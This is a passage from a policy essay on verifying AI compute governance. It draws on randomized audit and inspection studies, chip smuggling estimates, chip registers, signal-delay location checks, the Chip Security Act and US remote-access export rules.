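Letters change what people believe about audits, but Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, changed the actual probability of an audit. The experiment covered more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Officials in about half of the villages learned that an audit was certain, while the chance stayed at 4 percent in the others. Independent engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken counted the difference between that estimate and the official cost as missing money.

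Knowing that an audit was certain led officials to steal less from village road projects, reducing the share of spending that went missing from 27.7 to 19.2 percent, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of public policies. Officials put more materials into the roads and left the prices in their accounts unchanged. The audits had this effect even though many people considered the government agency that ran them corrupt. Encouraging more villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average.

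Still, raising the chance of an audit by 96 percentage points reduced theft by less than a third. The visit probability was 1, so the remaining theft must reflect a low visit detection rate, small penalties, or officials who didn't weigh the risk against the gain. An inspectorate that visited every data center every year could fail in the same way if its inspectors missed violations or violators went unpunished.

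A smaller increase had a large effect in Brazil, where the federal government audits municipalities chosen by lottery. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) describes an experiment that temporarily raised the annual chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 points. There was no detectable change in the quality of health care or in the share of cash transfers that went to eligible people.

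The Brazilian and Indonesian figures aren't directly comparable, because one comes from auditors' findings and the other from engineers' estimates. But the increase in the chance of an audit in Brazil was close to the 22.2 percent chance of a visit that a large data center needed in the example with a penalty of 200. The Brazilian result suggests that a chance of that size can influence officials who have something to lose. Neither experiment shows whether a 2.7 percent chance, the figure for small sites, deters anyone.

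### What a visit does afterward

Researchers can also compare places chosen in the lottery with places that were not chosen. This comparison measures only how a visit affects later behavior. It leaves out any deterrence from the lottery itself, because both groups faced the same odds before the draw.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption in a Brazilian municipality by 8 percent and raised the chance of later legal action by 20 percent. The paper's model attributes most of the reduction in corruption to mayors who came to expect consequences other than losing an election. The sample contained 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, so 292 audits were repeat visits.

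News of an audit also spread. Mayors know that the lottery exists but can't be sure how often it will run, so they learn from their own experience and other people's. A later version of *Do government audits reduce corruption?* reports that audits also affected corruption in neighboring municipalities that had local media. A data center inspectorate could get the same benefit cheaply by publishing each visit's location and findings, with trade secrets removed, as soon as the visit ends.

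The evidence from workplace safety looked strong at first but has since weakened. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected California workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 18 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt jobs, sales or firm survival.

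Researchers studying randomized safety inspections didn't have the list from which the safety agency had drawn its sample, so they had to find comparison firms by matching industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the study's evidence as moderate for this reason. A data center inspectorate can avoid the problem by archiving the full list and the result of every draw.

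The same three researchers later ran a much larger study with a proper lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates across the United States. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the work, reports that workplaces drawn for inspection had 3 percent fewer serious injuries than the others over the year of the draw and the next three. The result narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect was diluted because inspectors reached only about 80 percent of the workplaces drawn and also visited 24 percent of the others within three years. If the estimate is right, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries at a cost of $3,400, which is good value for a safety agency, but such a small effect is a weak basis for expecting one visit to reform a data center.

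### Visiting the same site again

Most studies of taxpayers find that an audit has a lasting effect. In Denmark, audited taxpayers declared substantially more self-reported income the next year. The Tax Policy Center's *Better Service, Better Data, Smarter Audits* summarizes research by Justin Nave, which found that American taxpayers reported about $1,000 more tax a year for the first four years after an audit. When Norway's tax agency randomly audited one item on the tax return, the people it caught complied better for six years, even though they paid no penalty.

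Audits improve compliance mainly among people whose violations the auditors found. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, which uses a large set of tax records, finds a lasting rise in reported income after audits in general, but no rise when the auditors assessed no extra income. Most people in the latter group were probably honest and had nothing to correct, but the worry is that others may have cheated without being caught.

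A taxpayer who has just been audited may think another audit is unlikely for a while. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell wouldn't land in the same place. A taxpayer can also learn from an audit how little auditors notice. Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports a laboratory experiment that varied the share of hidden income an audit uncovered. Compliance rose after effective audits and fell after ineffective ones.

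The type of audit seems to matter for a similar reason. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compares face-to-face audits with audits by mail, which cost less and which tax agencies increasingly use. Face-to-face audits generally increased later compliance substantially, while audits by mail sometimes reduced it. These results suggest that a data center inspectorate should request job logs and invoices in addition to visiting, even though it will be tempted to request them instead.

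They also complicate the earlier advice to keep visits short. If 1 percent of a site's chips are missing, 300 random checks fail to reveal it 5 percent of the time, but 150 checks fail 22 percent of the time and 100 fail 37 percent of the time. With shorter visits, more cheating operators would therefore go through an inspection without being caught. Around 150 checks may be a sensible compromise. An inspectorate could also vary the number from visit to visit, so that an operator that escaped detection once can't assume the next visit will involve as few checks.

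The bomb-crater effect is easier to deal with, because the separate daily draws described earlier leave a site's odds unchanged after a visit. Operators may not believe this until they get a second visit soon after the first, which would rarely happen at small sites. In the plan for 30 visits a year, each small site has about a 4 percent chance of a random visit, so around 11 of the 270 would get one. If staff used two of the ten targeted visits to return to two of those sites within months, each of the 11 would have nearly a one-in-five chance of a second visit. The chemical weapons inspectors went further and reserved a fifth of their visits for plants they had already seen.

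Large companies do respond to inspectors. Bayes Business School's *Tax audits cast a lingering chill over targeted firms, study suggests* describes research which found that firms paid more tax both during and after an audit, with compliance highest during it. The researchers attribute this to monitoring. Auditors examining old returns can also see confidential information about current and future contracts. At a data center, cameras and network taps left in place would prolong this close monitoring. However, the researchers also found that audited companies invested less.

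### When the violation is worth billions

The experiments measure average changes across many people, and an average improvement can be enough for some rules but too small for others. Suppose each of 300 operators has a 3 percent chance of cheating in a given year, for an average of nine violators. If a new inspection program cut that chance by 31 percent, as much as missing spending fell in Indonesia, about six would remain. That would be a good result for late reports of chip movements but a failure for a ban on dangerous training runs. To bring the chance of even one violation in a year below 10 percent, each operator's chance of cheating would have to fall to about 0.035 percent, a reduction of about 99 percent.

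None of the audit experiments comes close to that. The only gap of this size is between the two Danish evasion rates, 37 percent and 0.3 percent, and it came from third-party reports. The rates are for two kinds of income, so this isn't an experimental result, but the gap is hard to explain without the matching of records. For the most serious rules, adding independent records may therefore be more useful than adding visits.

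An average can also combine two kinds of change, since some people stop cheating and others only cheat less. Alm and Malézieux (2021), in *40 years of tax evasion games*, pooled individual results from 70 papers on laboratory experiments and found that audits and fines affect these two decisions differently. Cheating less helps when an operator diverts half as many chips, but a forbidden run planned at half the size may still be over the limit.

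Large AI companies might respond more or less strongly than the people in these experiments. The companies can afford analysts to work out the odds of being caught, which should make them behave more like the operators in the game-theoretic models. But they can also afford lawyers to reduce the penalty, and if a violation were worth billions, they might take risks that a village official would not. Individual managers might be easier to deter than the company, because a manager can go to prison and usually receives only a small part of the company's gain. The Brazilian result, in which the threat of legal action seems to have mattered most, gives some support for penalizing individuals.

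There is no experimental evidence for states, because nobody can randomly assign treaty inspections to 40 governments and compare how many cheat. The good record of nuclear inspectors at declared sites doesn't settle whether inspection deters cheating, since it may only have moved violations to secret sites. A government may also break an agreement because it fears a rival or is at war, and a somewhat higher chance of inspection would probably have little effect on that decision.

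### Could private auditors do some of the work?

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditors will monitor model safety. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that the companies signed in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

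These commitments don't cover counting chips or checking how data centers use them. But auditors who already had access to a company could take on that work, which could help an inspectorate with 30 visits a year. However, the company hires the auditor, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how unreliable this can make audits and how to improve them.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose the right to practice. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant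 cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different way of assigning and paying auditors, run at 473 plants alongside the inspection experiment described earlier. About half of the plants kept the old system. At the others, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, from a central pool. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

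Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73 percent of the readings fell just below it. When engineers measured the same plants, 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing better firms.

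The figures also give a rough estimate of the share of violations that auditors reported to the regulator. Under the old system, about 44 percent of readings should have shown a violation and about 16 percent did, so auditors reported roughly a third of violations. Under the new system, about 38 percent should have and 33 percent did, so they reported about 86 percent.

Suppose private auditors visited all 300 declared sites once a year, found 90 percent of lasting violations such as missing chips, and reported 86 percent of what they found. The chance of detection at every site would be about 77 percent, compared with 2.4 percent at small sites in the example where the inspectorate made 14 visits itself. At the old Gujarat reporting rate, the chance would still be 31 percent, but this figure is misleading because an operator that chooses its own auditor can look for one that will report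 nothing, and the operators with the most to hide have the most reason to do so.

The six companies' auditors will work under something closer to the old system:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Six AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Presumably the company |
| Repeat measurements | Very few | 20 percent of readings | None announced |
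| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year | None announced |
| Who can punish a violation | The state regulator | The state regulator | Nobody, under a voluntary accord |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The market is also more concentrated than Gujarat's. Five companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so an auditor that lost one of them as a client could lose a large share of its business.

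An inspectorate could copy the Gujarat reforms by charging every operator a fee, paying auditors from the pooled fees and assigning them to sites at random. It should probably copy all the parts together, because the researchers tested them only as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat checks leaves auditors free to take money on the side, and repeat checks are a weak incentive while plants can reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. Pay for accuracy seems to have helped too, since reported pollution jumped when it began in the second year, but that comparison wasn't randomized.

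Repeating 20 percent of the audits at 300 sites would take 60 visits a year, twice what the inspectorate can make. Its random visits could double as repeat checks, but under the plan for 30 visits they would reach about 30 percent of large sites and 4 percent of small ones. Bribery would be hard to deter at small sites, because the deterrence threshold applies to auditors as well as operators. If repeat checks always reveal a false report and inspectors repeat 20 percent of audits, an auditor would gain on average by taking a bribe unless exposure would cost more than 4 times the bribe. If they repeat 4 percent, exposure would have to cost more than 24 times the bribe.

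A Gujarat auditor earning $900 a year to audit a plant probably had a reputation worth more than most plants would pay for a false reading. A data center operator planning a violation worth $1 billion could offer $50 million, and few audit firms have $200 million to lose, let alone $1.2 billion. Large bribes are hard to keep secret, though, and an operator that learned which auditors were coming only a few days ahead would have little time to arrange one. The inspectorate could also send auditors from two firms together, so that the operator would have to corrupt both. It should inspect the largest campuses itself and leave routine counting at small sites to the auditors.

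Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in response to the results. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL reports that emissions fell 28 percent during the experiment. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

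Honest audits changed behavior at those plants because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Under the accord, an auditor's bad report would go to a committee of the company's own board.

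## What if chips or data centers are missing from the list?

A random draw can select only what is on the list. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 chips and keeps another 5,000 in a building it never mentions. Inspectors could read all 20,000 serial numbers, find every chip in place and still learn nothing about the other 5,000. Doubling the number of visits wouldn't help, because the chance of drawing an undeclared chip would still be zero.

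### Iraq before 1991

Inspections of declared material can miss undeclared work, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. During the 1980s, the IAEA regularly inspected the declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, and found it in place. At the same time, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and constructing undeclared enrichment plants elsewhere. Inspectors went where the declared material was and had no routine right to look in other buildings there. They uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to open its sites.

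The inspectors had been right about the declared material they checked, but it was a mistake to treat their clean report as reassurance about the whole country.

An operator that can cheat at either a declared site or a hidden one will choose the one with the higher expected profit. In the earlier example, a large violation earns 50 if undetected and brings a penalty of 200 if caught, so the deterrence threshold is a 20 percent chance of detection. If a hidden site has only a 5 percent chance of discovery, cheating there earns 37.5 on average, however often inspectors visit the declared sites. The inspectorate can raise the chance of discovery or make hiding more expensive. For example, if a secret building and its power supply cost 30, an 8 percent chance of discovery is enough to remove the expected profit.

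### How many chips go missing

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the number at 466,000, with a 90 percent interval of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of the chips were newer models, so they amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

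Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results.

| Method | Calculation | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Alleged cases, reduced for doubtful claims and scaled up for undetected smuggling | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | Number of sellers in China times chips sold by each, plus an allowance for private deals | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
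| Combined | Weighted average of the two | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion method starts from indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. One is the alleged $2.5 billion Super Micro scheme, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling. Epoch AI discounts both cases in its model and allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing.

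The assumed detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion, but considers rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If the known cases came to 130,000 H100-equivalents after discounts, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and about 160,000 at 80 percent. The estimate of a quarter is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

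The resale method also relies on guesswork. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Other researchers have reached similar totals, but their agreement is weak support because the estimates overlap. One published by the newsletter ChinaTalk builds on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's resale method borrows from the same CNAS work.

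Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price of the Super Micro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because an exporter has a reason to mislabel servers when they leave Malaysia but less reason when they arrive in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap is only an indication of smuggling.

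Malaysian officials recently intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers that the shipper had falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). On November 30, the server maker Gigabyte said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

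*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the nonprofit C4ADS, traced individual purchases through government, trade and company records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These purchases add up to less than half a percent of the Malaysian trade gap, since Kondi counted only chips named in the records. But they show how small the shipments that customs officers have to catch can be. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

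If 3 percent of the chips on a complete worldwide list had vanished, about 100 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Getting chips onto the list before they disappear is harder.

### Following chips from the factory

Smuggling is easier because chips change hands so often, and each sale is a chance to divert them. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in an interview that a chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user.

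A register would record each of these steps. The factory enters a serial number when it finishes a chip, and both seller and buyer report every later transfer. If a reseller has received 1,000 chips, sold 700 and scrapped 50, it should have 250 in stock, and an inspector can ask to see any of them. To lie successfully, the reseller would need a buyer willing to confirm a false sale, and that buyer would then have to account for the chips itself. CNAS (2025) proposes a requirement to notify BIS of each export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which would be a first step toward such a register.

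Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips in this way rather than relying on a search for secret data centers. They expect hidden data centers to be hard to find, and distributed training would let an operator spread its work over many of them. Chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor, and they are closer than buildings to what the rules are meant to control. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for data centers as a second line of defense.

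The argument is strongest for chips that factories haven't made yet. Tens of millions of H100-equivalents are already in use, and inspectors setting up a new register would have to rely on owners' declarations for many of them or reconstruct their history from sales records. A state with its own chip factories could also leave part of their output off the register, so an international inspectorate would need people or cameras at the factory gates.

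Operators could also hide chips by falsely reporting them as scrapped. Suppose they retire 5 percent of 50 million chips each year. If 1 percent of the scrapping reports were false, 25,000 working chips would leave the register every year. If those were H100s, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a month. Operators should therefore have to hand in retired chips or destroy them in front of a witness.

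An audit of Megaspeed shows how much sales records can help inspectors tell whether chips are missing. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia looked for them in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

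With 37 percent of the chips unaccounted for, an inspector who drew ten serial numbers from the import records would have had a 99 percent chance of noticing that chips were missing. The same inspector would have found nothing wrong if the ten had come from a list of the chips that Megaspeed could show.

Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said it had "counted every one". The company hasn't said how many it found in the warehouses. If it counted on different dates without matching serial numbers, it may have counted some chips twice. An independent inspectorate could settle such a dispute by publishing its method and how many serial numbers it matched.

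### Looking for undeclared buildings

Some chips will be missing from any register, so the inspectorate also needs ways to find the buildings that house them. Satellites are good at spotting the largest campuses. But 10,000 H100s, which can complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about two weeks, need only about 14 megawatts, including their servers and cooling. Epoch AI's database of data centers is weakest below 100 megawatts.

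Electricity records may be more useful, because chips in use draw power. In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would need over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. That comparison would have justified a visit long before anyone searched for the servers, though it doesn't prove diversion.

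Inspectors can also estimate how many sites are missing. Suppose operators declare 300 sites, and analysts who haven't seen the list find 100 data centers from satellite images and building permits. If 90 of those are on the list, the list covers about 90 percent of all sites, which implies a total of about 333 sites, 33 of them undeclared. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by tagging some and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in the next catch. But an operator that keeps a site off the list will probably disguise it from satellites too, so the true number of undeclared sites is likely to be higher than 33.

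Inspectors could draw a few sites from lists that the operators didn't write, such as a utility's largest customers or the buyers of industrial cooling equipment. Most of these sites would be ordinary factories, and many visits could end as soon as inspectors saw what the building was. But this would give a hidden data center some chance of being selected.

Inspectors can also learn about a hidden site from people who work there. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note that inspectors can use them to test almost any claim. If 50 people know about a secret data center and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one does, which is far higher than most of the visit probabilities discussed so far. The 2 percent is a guess, though, and in a country that imprisons informants, the chance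 of reporting could be close to zero for everyone at once.

### Measuring distance with a signal

A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server sends it a fresh random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the time that passes. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that the chip is at most

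d = 150 × t kilometers

away. In ordinary optical fiber, signals travel about a third more slowly, so the real distance is usually shorter.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest sizable part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so a signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be there. A data center just across the water in Malaysia could normally meet that limit easily. The test is harder to use in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond, and delays in the network equipment and the chip's software could use up that time.

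An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a chip can seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, and several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

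*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds this method much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. It also finds that software alone could probably verify location at a fairly low cost, and recommends combining the method with a central chip registry. Without a registry, the server would have no list of the chips that should reply. Scher and Thiergart add that the method needs no access to the building and can reveal only a chip's general location, which may make it easier for operators to accept.

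A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key can have another machine answer for it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware instead, which would be harder to copy. The method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. With a million chips, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms each time the server checked them all.

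### Why CSET prefers signals to visits

In an October 2026 CSET report, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared these signal-delay checks with the alternatives. They assessed whether each of five categories of method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Category | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Yes |
| Mail-in inspections | No |
| Video inspections | No |
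| Inventory management tools | No |
| Geolocation: signal delay | Yes |
| Geolocation: satellite positioning (GPS) | No |
| Geolocation: inferring location from nearby networks | No |

According to Tavenner, all the methods that failed did so at least partly on security. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

The researchers then modeled how much each of the two that passed would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect, across more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any scenario.

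Once the servers and software exist, sending another signal costs almost nothing. Checking 50,000 chips every week means 2.6 million checks a year. Inspectors who needed ten seconds for each serial number would spend about 7,200 hours on this, nearly four working years, before any travel. Sampling greatly reduces that work, but it only estimates how many chips are missing, whereas signals can test every chip and show which ones failed to respond.

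The simulations evidently didn't include smugglers who could fake every reply. Signal-delay checks would detect nothing in that case, and an inspection that found even one missing chip would do better. Leaving this case out may be reasonable for the resellers and shell companies in today's smuggling cases, but a state that wanted chips for a forbidden training run could spend far more on extracting keys. The comparison also covers only where chips are, because a signal's delay doesn't show what a chip computes.

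CSET keeps physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on alerts. If 400 chips in one building stop responding, for example, someone has to find out whether they were smuggled or a technician changed a firewall. BIS could also use the alerts to choose inspection targets, a task its specialists have often done with spreadsheets.

Random visits serve a different purpose, which is to find copied keys. Inspectors would pick chips at random from those that appear to be replying normally from a declared site, and ask to see them. They could then unplug each one and check that its replies stop. If 1 percent of the replies were fake, 300 such checks would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one. Without these visits, a smuggler that had managed to copy keys would look like an honest operator.

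Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

### Objections to tracking

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the law, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Nvidia has since reportedly made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's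 *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This suggests that some form of tracking is practical.

Nvidia also says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, replies that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's work. That addresses the fear of remote shutdown, but it does less to address the general worry about security, since any new software that replies to outside signals gives attackers something else to probe.

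Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be doing work for an American firm, or a middleman linked to China might be using it to train models. The first point looks weaker now than when the article appeared in May 2025, because signal-delay checks need only an occasional reply. The second point is right, as Megaspeed shows. It rented many of its chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and even a perfect location check would have found those chips in their expected locations.

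### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the proposed law, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). It was still not law in November 2026, but senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill.

As first written, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips. An August 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) allowed a year, and required a chip to have the verification mechanism before it is exported or moved to a new owner within a foreign country.

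The most interesting wording for an inspectorate is in a U.S. House of Representatives draft substitute for the bill, which defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include physical checks as well as software. The first example is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The second is a periodic certificate from an American company that all of its chips are accounted for, provided that the company keeps secure control of them. The third is signal-delay checks. CAIS Action Fund notes that the audits would give an option to data centers that can't answer outside signals because they are cut off from the internet for security.

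The audit clause requires periodic audits but not random ones, so a company could comply by having someone count its chips every January. If 10,000 H100s were removed in February, they could run elsewhere for 11 months before the next count, long enough for about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An operator that knew the date could also borrow chips to replace the missing ones during the count. Congress could fix much of this by requiring that some audits come at random times and that auditors draw the serial numbers themselves. This would cost little because the number of audits could stay the same.

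### Who is renting the chips?

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, covers chips that stay in place but are used remotely by someone else. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing over the internet isn't an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments.

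Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

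The rule adds up the capacity of data centers that share work over a network. It also covers later changes, such as an operator that starts with American customers and then rents the same chips to a Chinese one. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories are also expected to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect ownership.

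Operators therefore also have to keep a list of their customers and those customers' owners. Like a list of chips, it can be incomplete. A shell company in Singapore may look like a local customer until somebody traces its owners. Inspectors could draw a random sample of rental contracts and follow the payments, but they would miss any deal the operator kept off its books. A customer might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers, which would keep each site below the threshold unless BIS treated the sites as linked.

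The rule should at least improve the list of chips. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters can be exempt, but the exporter then has to report the transaction. Either way, BIS gets a record of new chips entering these countries, and its inspectors can draw their sample from that record instead of from what the buyer chooses to show them.

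## What detection rate does each kind of rule need?

Some rules need a detection rate high enough to deter violations, while others need one high enough to catch violations before they do harm, and the two rates can be very different. An operator that weighs a fine against a profit may comply even if inspectors have only a one-in-five chance of catching it. With the same chance of detection, an operator that goes ahead anyway will finish its forbidden training run four times out of five.

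*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) describes deterrence as the usual aim of inspections. Under its model agreement with states, the IAEA seeks "timely detection" of missing nuclear material as well as deterrence through the risk of early detection, as Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) note in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*.

### What American negotiators meant by "adequate"

No inspection system finds every violation, so American officials have long accepted a narrower standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, in the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger.

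The Reagan administration considered this too lax. It argued that the Soviet Union might break minor provisions for no military advantage, and that ignoring those violations would hurt the United States politically. Its standard, "effective verification", therefore covered smaller violations too. In practice the two standards were similar. Testifying in 1988 for a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the negotiator Paul Nitze claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union couldn't deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States getting some sign of it.

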